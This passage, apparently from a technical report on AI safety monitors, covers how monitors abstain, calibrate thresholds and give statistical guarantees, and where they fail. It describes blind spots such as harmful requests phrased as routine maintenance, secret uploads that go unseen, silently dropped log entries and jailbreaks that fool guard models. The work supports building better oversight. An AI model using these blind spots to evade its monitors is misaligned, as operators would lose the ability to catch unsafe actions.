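The entropy and probe signals were only moderately correlated, so Phillips and colleagues combined them in a simple statistical model. Across three sets of questions, the combination usually left fewer errors among the answers given than entropy alone did. The difference mattered most when the error rate had to be low. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods could not bring the error rate below 15 percent while still answering a worthwhile share of questions. Adding the probe reduced the lowest error rate they could reach.

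The clearest exception was the hardest set, a collection of medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its target error rate. The researchers point out that the probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. This is a problem because a monitor most needs its confidence signal on the cases it judges badly. A probe for a monitor would also need a record of which past verdicts were right, and questions like "was this session an attempted theft?" often lack the answer key that trivia questions have.

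### Inputs unlike anything in the calibration set

Unlike these signals, a detector of unfamiliar inputs directly measures whether an input resembles any the monitor has processed before. In a common design, the operator stores the monitor's activations for the cases in the calibration set (labelled cases kept apart from training and testing) and measures how far a new input's activations are from the nearest stored ones. The monitor abstains if the distance exceeds a limit, such as one that 99 percent of known cases fall within. The operator can set this limit without any unsafe examples.

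The detector measures novelty, which is only loosely related to danger. It will flag a harmless session in a rare programming language, and it may miss a harmful request phrased as routine maintenance, because that request resembles thousands of ordinary ones.

A guard's own probability is a poor substitute for such a detector. Liu and colleagues tested guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. WildGuard classified the prompts well, scoring 92.8 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9 percent.

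LLaDA-Guard's method might also help a monitor detect unfamiliar text. If a text is very improbable under both labels, the model has probably seen little like it. The final score loses this information because it keeps only the difference between the two likelihoods. Lek and colleagues evaluated that difference, and it is an open question whether low likelihood under both labels would be a good sign of unfamiliar text.

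### Missing evidence: true, false or "?"

Runtime verification has the most exact account of missing evidence. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) define a monitor with three possible verdicts. The verdict depends on every complete run of the system that is compatible with the monitor's observations so far. It is "true" if the rule holds in all of those runs, "false" if the rule fails in all of them, and "?" otherwise.

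Suppose a system performs ordinary steps for a while, then produces either an event *r* or an error *e*, and after that performs only ordinary steps. A monitor checks the rule that no error ever occurs, without using a confidence score. While it has observed only ordinary steps, both outcomes are still possible, so its verdict is "?". The verdict becomes "false" if the monitor observes *e* and "true" if it observes *r*, because the system never produces both.

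A monitor must know how the system behaves to return the verdict "true". If it must allow for any behaviour, it can refute a rule of the form "never do X" but cannot confirm the rule while the system is still running. Many rules for AI agents have this form, such as a rule against contacting an outside server after reading a customer's record. The correct verdict on that rule remains "?" until the agent breaks it or the session ends with a complete log. An operator who certifies the agent because it has not broken the rule so far is treating "?" as "true".

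Bollig proves that no later observation can change a verdict of "true" or "false". The experiment with gradually revealed prompts shows, however, that guard scores can change as more of the prompt appears.

The verdict "?" may also be permanent. No finite log can confirm or refute the rule that an agent will keep reporting to its operator forever, because the agent could always stop later or, having stopped, start again. Poor visibility has the same effect. If a monitor cannot see network traffic, and a session with a secret upload looks exactly like one without, waiting will not resolve the verdict.

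When the developer has a suitable formal model of the system, an algorithm can determine in advance whether a definite verdict always remains possible. Even when it does, there may be no limit on how long the verdict takes. In one of Bollig's examples, the system can repeat an uninformative step for any length of time before the monitor can tell which course it has taken, so in practice the operator needs a time limit.

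This method fails when evidence is missing and the monitor has no sign of it. In another of Bollig's examples, the monitor cannot see an error directly but can infer it by counting every step, because the error leaves a blank step where an ordinary one should be. If the logging software silently drops blank entries, the monitor will conclude that no error has occurred so far, and its reasoning will be valid for the log it received.

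Guard models and probes have no counterpart to "?" and compute a score for whatever text arrives, complete or not. An operator can list the evidence a verdict requires, such as the user's instructions and the results of each command, and add a simple rule that abstains before scoring if any of it is missing.

### When the policy does not settle the case

Sometimes a monitor cannot decide because the rule is unclear. If the rule doesn't say whether a contractor counts as an outsider, more evidence about the session will not settle the question. A monitor can detect such cases by giving its judge the same session under two reasonable readings of the rule. If the judge flags an email to the contractor under one reading and certifies it under the other, the monitor should abstain and name the rule. Disagreement among human labellers is another sign, but people also disagree because the facts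 are unclear or because they are careless, so the operator learns more if labellers can choose between "not enough information" and "unclear rule".

The usual confidence signals are weak here. A judge may have learned one reading of the rule during training and may apply it every time. It will then assign a high probability to its verdict and give the same verdict on repeated runs, even though the company never chose that reading.

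Benchmarks can hide uncertainty about policy, because their labels already reflect someone's policy. Lek and colleagues used a test of excessive blocking, but kept only the prompts that annotators had marked as harmless and dropped those marked as controversial. That makes sense for counting false positives, but it removes the cases where a monitor might rightly abstain because it is unsure what the policy should be.

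Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the guard model Aegis, "defensive" and "permissive". The permissive version had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on OpenAI's moderation data, 15.7 percent against 30.2, but the defensive version had the lower ECE on Aegis's own test set, 16.4 percent against 22.6. The most likely explanation is that the people who labelled the two datasets used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. If so, part of the apparent miscalibration is a disagreement about policy.

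### Choosing "unsure" or having it imposed

In the methods described so far, the monitor produces a signal and the operator applies a threshold to it. The operator can instead let a language model decide for itself when to answer "unsure", but permission alone achieves little. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests with unanswerable and underspecified questions, found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining and that training for reasoning made models worse at it. Those models are now old. Developers can also train a model specifically to abstain, an approach that has recently been tested.

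Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared trained abstention with an outside threshold, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. A model that answers fewer questions can easily have a lower error rate, so they adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share. (Even abstaining at random reduces the number of wrong answers given.)

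They then separated giving better answers from being better at picking out bad ones, since both reduce errors. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds 30 answers, of which 24 are wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23 percent. If a second system withholds the same 30 answers, but training has corrected five of the remaining errors, it has 11 errors left, or 16 percent. Its lower error rate makes it look better at abstaining, although it is no better at picking out bad answers.

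Of the answers withheld by a model trained to abstain with TruthRL, 84.3 percent would have been wrong. For answers withheld using a threshold on semantic entropy, which requires no such training, the figure was 84.6 percent. It was only 59.5 percent with a threshold on the model's average log-probability, so the choice of signal mattered a great deal. TruthRL still led to fewer errors overall because its training had also improved the answers.

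Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and added a threshold on a correctness probe. At matched coverage, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but the probe kept working because the researchers refitted it after training. A monitor's probe will likely need refitting too whenever the monitor is updated.

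The outside threshold also gives the operator more control over how often the monitor abstains. TruthRL rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with −1, and the developer chooses the reward for abstaining. A model that maximised its expected reward would answer when it was more than 75 percent sure if abstaining earned 0.5, and when it was more than 25 percent sure if abstaining earned −0.5. In eight of nine settings, however, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three abstention rewards that Zhang and colleagues tried, a smaller change than one would expect. An operator whose review queue is filling up can move a threshold the same day, but cannot count on retraining the model with a different reward to change the abstention rate.

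Applying a threshold to a model that already abstains can make it abstain more often, but cannot recover the verdicts it did not give. The experiments tested factual questions rather than monitoring, and a larger judge might behave differently. Still, they give little reason to train a monitor to answer "unsure" when a good outside signal is available.

A middle course is to include "I don't know" among a model's possible answers. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Fastino Labs that scores a fixed list of answers in one step, without generating text. For knowledge questions, the list includes "I don't know", and the developers trained the model to prefer that answer where an earlier version had lacked confidence. Because "I don't know" gets its own probability, an operator could set a threshold on it, so that the model abstains even when another answer scores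 higher. The model's ECE was 2.0 percent on a public leaderboard with hidden test questions, far lower than that of any guard model in the 2026 comparison. But the leaderboard covers general decisions, so the result does not establish how well the model's confidence would match its accuracy as a safety monitor.

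## How the threshold trades coverage against false assurance

Even with a signal of uncertainty, the operator has to choose how sure the monitor must be before it certifies an output and how sure it must be before it flags one. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false certificates but make the monitor abstain on more outputs.

In the following invented example, a monitor scores 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. In setting A, it has a single cut-off and never abstains. In setting B, it abstains on a narrow range of scores around that cut-off, and in setting C, on a wide range.

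| Invented example | A: never abstains | B: abstains on 1,000 | C: abstains on 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified and safe | 9,560 | 8,788 | 5,848 |
| Certified but unsafe | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 150 |
| No verdict | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

These counts give the following rates. The last column is for a monitor that certifies everything.

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B | C | Certify all |
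|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How often does the monitor give a verdict? | 100% | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Certification rate | How much of the traffic does it certify? | 96% | 88% | 58.5% | 100% |
| False assurance rate | How likely is a certified output to be unsafe? | 0.42% | 0.14% | 0.034% | 1% |
| Missed share | How likely is an unsafe output to get a certificate? | 40% | 12% | 2% | 100% |
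| Overall false assurance | How much of all traffic is unsafe and certified? | 0.40% | 0.12% | 0.02% | 1% |

The first 1,000 abstentions withdraw 800 certificates, of which 28 were false, or about one in 29. The next 3,000 abstentions withdraw 2,950 certificates, of which only 10 were false, or one in 295.

Whether those 3,000 are worth it depends on the risk among the outputs that lose their certificates, not on the average risk. With the costs used earlier (1,000 for a false certificate and 2 for an abstention), a monitor should certify only when the risk is below 0.2 percent. Setting B's overall false assurance rate is 0.14 percent, but the least certain third of its certificates, the 2,950 that disappear in setting C, are unsafe 0.34 percent of the time. Abstaining on those outputs therefore has a lower expected cost than certifying them. If an abstention cost 5 instead of 2, the limit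 would be 0.5 percent and the operator would do better to stay with setting B.

### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers usually draw this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate among the remaining verdicts on the vertical axis. In the invented example, the curve for the false assurance rate starts at 0.42 percent at full coverage, drops steeply to 0.14 percent at 90 percent coverage, then flattens out and reaches 0.034 percent at 60 percent coverage. If the monitor abstained at random, the curve would be a flat line at 0.42 percent, because good and bad certificates would be removed in proportion. The better the monitor's score separates good certificates from bad ones, the further the curve falls below that line.

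The left end of such a curve is unreliable. At 60 percent coverage only two unsafe certificates remain, so a third would raise the false assurance rate by half. The rate can also rise as the operator tightens the threshold. If those two outputs are among the 100 the monitor is surest about, and only those 100 are still certified, the rate rises to 2 percent.

Most published curves count both kinds of wrong verdict together. Setting A has 40 false certificates and 340 wrong flags, so a standard curve would start at an error rate of 3.8 percent and mainly reflect the wrong flags. A developer could improve that curve considerably by reducing only the wrong flags, so an operator worried about false assurance needs a separate curve for false certificates.

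*CorrectGuard* (2026) takes the standard approach. It adds a second model that predicts whether a guard model's decision is correct, and keeps the decisions most likely to be correct. With Qwen3Guard as the guard, about 36 percent of decisions could pass without further review if the operator tolerated errors in 10 percent of them.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, drew curves for a range of language models acting as content moderators, which had to flag a text or let it through. The test had about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. When each model kept only the half of its verdicts it was most confident in, every one of the six general-purpose models did better than with random abstention. But they did not gain equally:

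| Model | Error rate, all verdicts | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

OLMo-2-7B also had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking. Its stated confidence matched its average accuracy fairly well but was a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong. Hu also rescaled each model's confidence with a single correction factor. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change the curves, as Rabanser's point about wrong rankings would suggest.

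### The base-rate trap

A monitor that certifies all 10,000 outputs in the example has a false assurance rate of 1 percent, because the base rate, the share of outputs that are unsafe before monitoring, is 1 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99 percent of its certificates are correct, even though the monitor catches nothing. The failure is visible in the missed share, which is 100 percent.

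The same effect makes false assurance rates hard to compare between tests. In Hu's benchmark, where half the items are harmful, OLMo-2-7B let through 54 percent of the harmful items and 90 percent of the harmless ones, so about 37 percent of what it let through was harmful. If only 1 percent of items were harmful and the model made mistakes at the same rates, that figure would fall to 0.6 percent, even though the model would still miss 54 percent of the harmful items.

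A cost calculation can mislead in the same way. Hu compares moderators by the formula (1 − π) × *FA* + π × λ × *Miss*, where π is the share of items that are harmful, *FA* is the share of harmless items flagged, *Miss* is the share of harmful items let through, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With equal costs and at most 5 percent harmful items, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost of the models. At 1 percent harmful items, its cost is about 0.10, but a monitor that certified everything would cost only 0.01, which suggests that equal costs are wrong for rare and serious harm. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the ratio in the earlier worked example, certifying everything costs 1.00, OLMo-2-7B costs 0.64, and Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest cost at 0.27. These figures probably overstate the false alarms in ordinary traffic, since one of the seven benchmarks consists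 largely of harmless prompts designed to look dangerous.

The missed share can also mislead on its own, because a monitor that flags everything has a missed share of zero, and it is hard to measure in use. An operator can estimate the false assurance rate by checking a random sample of certified outputs, but to estimate the missed share, they must also estimate how many of the flagged and undecided outputs were unsafe.

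### A guarantee that a monitor can meet by doing nothing

Suppose a contract requires overall false assurance to stay below 0.1 percent. A monitor can meet it by certifying nothing, so the requirement is a weaker safety promise than it looks.

The proof takes one line. If a monitor certifies *C* of *N* outputs, and *U* of the certified ones are unsafe, then

*U*/*N* = (*C*/*N*) × (*U*/*C*).

Overall false assurance is the certification rate times the false assurance rate. A monitor that certifies nothing therefore meets any limit on overall false assurance. With a limit of 0.1 percent, a monitor could certify ten out of 10,000 outputs, all of them unsafe, and still comply.

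A limit can also be too loose to rule out any monitor. Overall false assurance cannot exceed the base rate, because only unsafe outputs can be falsely certified. In the invented example, every possible monitor meets a limit of 1 percent, even one that certifies all the unsafe outputs and flags all the safe ones.

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) builds a theory on this product. In the paper, a security team receives alerts about attacks on a network. A language model either names the attack technique behind an alert, so that an automatic response can start, or leaves the alert to an analyst. Naming a technique counts as certifying here because it ends human review. Li tested six models on three datasets, aiming to give a wrong automatic label to no more than 5 percent of all alerts.

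Gemma-2 met the 5 percent target on the RT-IoT2022 dataset, with wrong labels on 3.6 percent of all alerts. But it labelled only 9.9 percent of the alerts, and 36.3 percent of those labels were wrong. An analyst who trusted its labels because it had met the target would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

As a remedy, Li also requires the system to act on a minimum share of cases. If overall error is at most α and the system acts on at least a share ρ of cases, the error rate among those it acts on is at most α/ρ. With α at 5 percent and ρ at 80 percent, at most 6.25 percent of automatic labels are wrong, and at least 75 percent of all alerts get a correct automatic label.

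With a minimum of 50 percent, 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset passed. For the two that failed, Li checked every possible threshold against the test labels. Within the 5 percent limit, no threshold would have let Gemma-2 act on more than about 12 percent of the RT-IoT2022 alerts, or Mistral on more than 38 percent of the alerts in another dataset. An operator in either case needs a better model or a looser limit, because adjusting the threshold won't be enough. The threshold was the problem for Gemma-2 on the dataset where Mistral failed. Gemma-2 acted on 55 percent of those alerts, and a different threshold, which Li chose without using the test labels, raised this to 60.5 percent within the same limit.

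The theory began with a classifier that had apparently met its target by never acting. Li later retrained it 20 times, could not reproduce the result, and withdrew the claim. The withdrawal does not affect the proof, but complete inaction remains only a theoretical possibility in this work. The observed failure, acting rarely and badly, is milder.

For a monitor that can also flag, the minimum should apply to the certification rate rather than coverage, because a monitor that flags everything has full coverage but certifies nothing. A minimum certification rate can still force bad verdicts, as minimum coverage can. If an attack makes half of the traffic unsafe, a monitor that must certify at least 80 percent of outputs has to certify some unsafe ones. Treating a missed minimum as a reason to investigate would be safer than letting the system lower its threshold automatically.

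### Coarser labels hide errors too

Li proves that every mistake a classifier would make if it always gave an answer falls into one of three groups: the system acts on it, the system passes the case to a person, or the definition of "correct" is loose enough that nobody counts it. Abstaining moves mistakes into the second group and coarser labels move them into the third, but neither improves the classifier itself.

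Suppose that 25 of the 40 unsafe outputs certified in setting A are minor policy violations and 15 are severe. If the operator decides to report only severe violations as unsafe, overall false assurance drops from 0.40 to 0.15 percent, with no change to the monitor or the outputs it certifies. There may be good reasons for that decision, but a reader who sees only the new figure will think the monitor has improved.

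Coarse labels can in theory hide every error, and Li gives a case in which the error rate is 100 percent with fine labels and zero with coarse ones. The effect can also be negligible in practice. Li trained a classifier on detailed attack types and then merged these into broader categories. Among 47,425 test alerts, with the limit at 5 percent, merging the labels hid only about one error, because the classifier rarely confused attacks within the same category. An operator can measure the effect by computing the error rate under both sets of labels, and can publish the difference.

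### The least a monitor can abstain

A strict target may be out of reach unless the system abstains a great deal. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the minimum. Let μ be the base risk, meaning the error rate when the system always answers, and let α be the highest error rate that the operator accepts among the answers given. If μ is greater than α, the system must abstain on at least

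(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its cases.

The formula follows from counting errors. Let *e* be the share of cases the system answers. Errors among these make up at most α*e* of all cases. The system abstains on the remaining share, 1 − *e*, and at most all of those answers would have been wrong. The errors in both groups add up to μ, so μ ≤ α*e* + 1 − *e*. Solving for 1 − *e* gives the formula.

In one of Kotte's cases, a language model with 3 billion parameters picked out the names of people, places and organisations in text. Its base risk was 0.42 and the target was 0.10, so it had to abstain on at least 0.32/0.90, or 35.6 percent, of cases. If 42 of 100 answers are wrong, withholding 35.6 of the wrong ones leaves 6.4 errors among 64.4 answers, or about 10 percent. A model with 72 billion parameters had a base risk of 0.24 on the same task and a minimum of 15.6 percent. For one set of factual questions,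 where the models were wrong about 80 percent of the time, the minimum was 78.2 percent. Neither a different threshold nor a larger calibration set can lower these minimums, so it makes sense to measure the base risk, μ, before doing further work.

The minimum assumes that the system withholds only errors. Real signals also withhold correct answers, and each of those uses up an abstention without removing an error. If a share *q* of the withheld answers would have been wrong, the same count of errors gives a required abstention rate of (μ − α)/(*q* − α). In Kotte's case this means:

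| Share of withheld answers that would have been wrong | Required abstention |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35.6% |
| 84.6% | 43% |
| 59.5% | 65% |
| 42% (random abstention) | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues measured the middle two shares in separate experiments, for thresholds on semantic entropy and on average log-probability. If those shares held here, the system would answer 57 percent of cases with one signal and 35 percent with the other. With random abstention, the error rate among the answers stays at 42 percent however many the system withholds, so it can meet the target only by giving no answers.

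Kotte splits the excess over the minimum into two parts. One comes from the poor ordering just described. The other arises when answers can be partly wrong, as when a model finds three of four names, because withholding such an answer removes less than a whole error. A monitor that judges outputs only as safe or unsafe has just the ordering problem.

The formula also applies to certificates if μ is the share of unsafe outputs, α is the target false assurance rate, and both flags and abstentions count as withholding a certificate. In the invented example, the monitor in setting C withholds 4,150 certificates, while a monitor that ranked outputs perfectly could match its false assurance rate by withholding 97. When unsafe outputs are rare, the minimum share of certificates withheld is close to zero, so the share a monitor must withhold to reach a given false assurance rate depends almost entirely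 on the quality of its score.

*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) derives another minimum abstention rate from how much the available evidence reveals about whether an answer is correct. With very weak evidence (0.1 nats, a unit of information) and a 2 percent error target, the monitor must abstain on at least 67 percent of cases under this formula. The formula supports the general point that weak evidence forces more abstention, but it can't hold for every stream of outputs. If only 1 percent of outputs are unsafe, a monitor with no evidence can certify everything and meet a 2 percent target.

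### When the average improves and one group does not

All these rates are averages over the whole traffic. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the invented example are in a language that the monitor has rarely encountered, and that 20 of them are unsafe. The missed outputs could be divided like this:

| Unsafe outputs certified | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare language (20 unsafe) | 10 (50%) | 9 (45%) |
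| All other outputs (80 unsafe) | 30 (37.5%) | 3 (3.75%) |
| Total (100 unsafe) | 40 (40%) | 12 (12%) |

Abstaining has cut the total missed share by more than two thirds but has barely reduced it for the rare language. That language makes up a tenth of the traffic and now accounts for three quarters of the false certificates.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers. They chose five datasets in which a classifier can rely on a misleading shortcut. In one, a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. They divided each dataset into groups by the correct label and whether the shortcut was present, then raised the confidence threshold step by step.

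Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifier abstained more. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets. One of these contained 448,000 online comments that the classifier had to judge as toxic or not, with mentions of Christianity as the shortcut.

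Abstaining can raise the error rate for a group on which the classifier is usually wrong. A confidence threshold first removes the answers in which the classifier has the least confidence, and when there are two labels, answers given with almost no confidence are right about half the time. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 60 of 100 cases from some group, and abstaining removes 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones. It is then wrong on 40 of the remaining 60, so the error rate has risen from 60 to 67 percent. The same step lowers the error rate for a group on which the classifier starts above 50 percent accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, accuracy rises steadily with abstention if it starts at 50 percent or more and falls steadily if it starts lower.

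Abstention can make a monitor's remaining certificates for the group less reliable, though it cannot raise the group's missed share. Someone who receives a certificate for an output in the rare language may have less reason to trust it after the operator introduces abstention, even though the overall false assurance rate has fallen.

Jones and colleagues also tried a training method that minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. Classifiers trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, which developers often lack.

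According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), some algorithms now learn to abstain evenly across groups, but researchers usually check this only for broad groups, and abstaining on low confidence still burdens small subgroups most.

Equal abstention rates across groups may not be the right goal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, using one threshold for all pupils and abstaining about 20 percent of the time. The abstention rate was nearly the same for girls and boys, at 19 to 22 percent, but it was higher for older pupils, at 22 to 29 percent in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15 to 18 percent in years 5 to 8. The researchers do not consider this difference unfair, because they attribute it to how hard the predictions are, and they note that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each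 group.

A monitor usually cannot equalize both abstention and false assurance rates across groups of outputs, such as those in different languages. If outputs in one language are harder to judge, equal abstention rates leave more false certificates in that language, while equal false assurance rates make its users wait for review more often. Equalizing false assurance seems preferable when a false certificate can do serious harm, provided that the reviewers can read the language. Either policy requires knowing which group an output belongs to and having enough unsafe examples from each group. With only 20 unsafe outputs in a rare language, the difference between missing 10 and missing 9 could easily be chance.

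There is little evidence yet on how large these differences are for current AI monitors. Hu reports no results by group or dialect, but one test item shows how a difference could arise. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents.

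## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

An operator who picks a threshold from labelled cases sees only a sample. If a monitor certifies 1,000 of those cases and four are unsafe, the true false assurance rate may be 0.4 percent, but it could easily be 0.8 percent. A statistical guarantee replaces the observed rate with an upper bound that allows for sampling error. If no threshold has a low enough bound, the monitor certifies nothing.

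### Score, bound, choose

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe the usual procedure for a model that answers questions or abstains. Applied to a monitor, it has four steps:

1. Run the monitor on a calibration set and record its score for each labelled output.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the outputs it would certify (*n*) and the unsafe ones among them (*k*).
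3. Compute an upper bound on the false assurance rate at that threshold.
4. Keep the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most the target α. If none passes, certify nothing.

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

*k*/*n* + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)).

The operator chooses δ, the probability that the bound is too low. The second term is a safety margin that shrinks as *n* grows.

In this hypothetical example, the calibration set has 6,000 outputs, a low score means an output is probably safe, and α and δ are both 5 percent. The operator tests thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one that fails.

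| Certify below | Certified | Unsafe among them | Observed rate | Hoeffding bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 4.3% | passes |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 3.7% | passes |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 75 | 2.5% | 4.7% | passes |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 160 | 4.0% | 5.9% | fails |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 300 | 6.0% | – | not tested |

The operator uses 0.3. The observed rate at 0.4 is also within the target, but the margin pushes the bound above it.

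Hoeffding's margin is the same whether errors are common or rare, so it is wider than necessary when they are rare. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution of *k*. At a threshold of 0.4, this bound is about 4.5 percent, so the threshold would pass and the monitor could certify 4,000 of the 6,000 outputs instead of 3,000.

### Why the scan stops at the first failure

Each test has up to a 5 percent chance of passing a threshold that it should reject. If an operator tests many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, the chance of keeping a threshold that should have been rejected can exceed 5 percent.

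One remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With five thresholds, each test uses a δ of 1 percent, the margins grow, and the bound at 0.3 rises to 5.3 percent, so the operator has to use 0.2 instead. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee this way, for a list of thresholds fixed in advance. But the algorithm they print tests every score in the calibration set at the full δ, so a programmer who copies it does not get the theorem's guarantee.

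A scan that moves from the strictest threshold to more permissive ones and stops at the first failure can test each threshold at the full δ, instead of dividing δ among them. Kotte uses this scan. It can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if it passes the strictest such threshold, which happens with probability at most δ. The order of the thresholds must be chosen without looking at the labels, but the error rate doesn't have to rise steadily from one threshold to the next.

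The scan can stop too early if it starts at a threshold with too few certified cases. With α and δ at 5 percent, a threshold needs at least 600 certified cases to pass under Hoeffding's bound, even if none is unsafe. A scan that starts at a threshold with 500 certified cases will therefore stop at once, although a later threshold might have passed.

### Randomised smoothing

A well-known certification routine that can return "abstain" comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turned an ordinary image classifier into one with a guarantee against such changes.

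Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most frequent label. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) summarises the certification routine. The routine uses a Clopper-Pearson bound to find a share *p* that the winning label very probably exceeds. If *p* is above one half, it returns the label and a radius, σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change to the image smaller than this radius can alter the label. With σ at 0.25 and *p* at 0.9, the radius is 0.32. If *p* is not above one half, the routine abstains.

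If 55 of 100 noisy copies get the label "panda", the 95 percent lower bound on that label's probability is about 0.46, so the routine abstains. If 550 of 1,000 do, the bound is about 0.52, and the routine certifies the label. The share is 55 percent in both cases, but only the larger sample is enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability is above one half.

The smoothing routine can resolve an abstention by making more noisy copies, as many as its computing budget allows, without any human labels. A monitor's operator can rarely resolve one so easily. The smoothing certificate is also narrower than a monitor's. Cohen and colleagues define it as showing that the prediction stays constant around the input, so a classifier that labels every noisy copy of a panda as a gibbon would also earn one. To account for this, they reported the share of images that were both correctly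 classified and certified, which was 49 percent on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5.

### On average or with high probability

The bounds above hold with high probability. If many operators each drew their own calibration set and followed the procedure, at most a share δ would get a threshold that exceeds the target.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate within the target on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. When each case is either right or wrong, the rule counts one extra error and accepts a threshold if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α. A 5 percent guarantee would still hold if half the operators had monitors with error rates of 2 percent and the other half 8 percent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) recommends the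 high-probability version when a single safety violation would do serious harm and there are enough calibration cases.

Even the high-probability guarantee is easy to misread, because it covers every run of the procedure, including those that end with no threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that is wrong 40 percent of the time whatever its confidence, when the target is 20 percent. The system can pass only by getting all 20 test cases right, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts, but whenever it does pass, 40 percent of the accepted answers are wrong.

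This matters when someone tests many monitors. Suppose a company tries 100 monitors. Ten can meet the target, and the other 90 cannot at any threshold. If each of the 90 has a 5 percent chance of passing, four or five will pass on average. Even if all ten good monitors pass too, nearly a third of the monitors with a "95 percent guarantee" will miss the target.

### Which rate the guarantee limits

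In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish two risks that an operator might want to limit. When outputs are classed only as safe or unsafe, the "marginal deployment risk" is overall false assurance. The "selective deployment risk" is the average false assurance rate in a batch of outputs, where a batch with no certificates counts as zero. They recommend limiting the marginal risk when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and the selective risk when each case that the system trusts should be low-risk.

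Basic conformal risk control limits overall false assurance, whose denominator is the total number of outputs and does not depend on the threshold. The false assurance rate is harder to limit because its denominator, the number of certified outputs, changes with the threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that standard methods avoid this problem by leaving out the denominator.

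Selection can also break the guarantee, which relies on exchangeability: the calibration cases and the new case must have been equally likely to arrive in any order. This may no longer be true of the cases a system keeps after selection. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proves that the selected cases stay exchangeable if the selection rule treats all cases alike, including the new one. A rule that sets its cutoff using only the calibration cases does not automatically qualify.

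Bai and Jin avoid these problems by using e-values. For each output, they use the calibration data to compute a non-negative number *E* such that the expected value of *E* times the output's unknown harm *L* is at most 1. If the system trusts an output only when *E* is at least 1/α, the expected harm from trusted outputs is at most α, because the harm *L* of a trusted output is then at most α*EL*. Another of their procedures controls the selective risk. Both procedures work for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, which would suit an operator who considers some unsafe outputs much worse than others.

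*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that neither kind of limit is guaranteed to hold for each group of outputs separately. The rare language in the earlier example would therefore need its own limit.

### A monitor that reads text as a model writes it

Schirmer and colleagues apply these methods to a monitor that works while a model is producing its output. After each step, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold. The alarm may stop the model, or it may work as an abstention by sending the case to a stronger verifier or a person. The monitor in effect certifies any output that finishes without an alarm.

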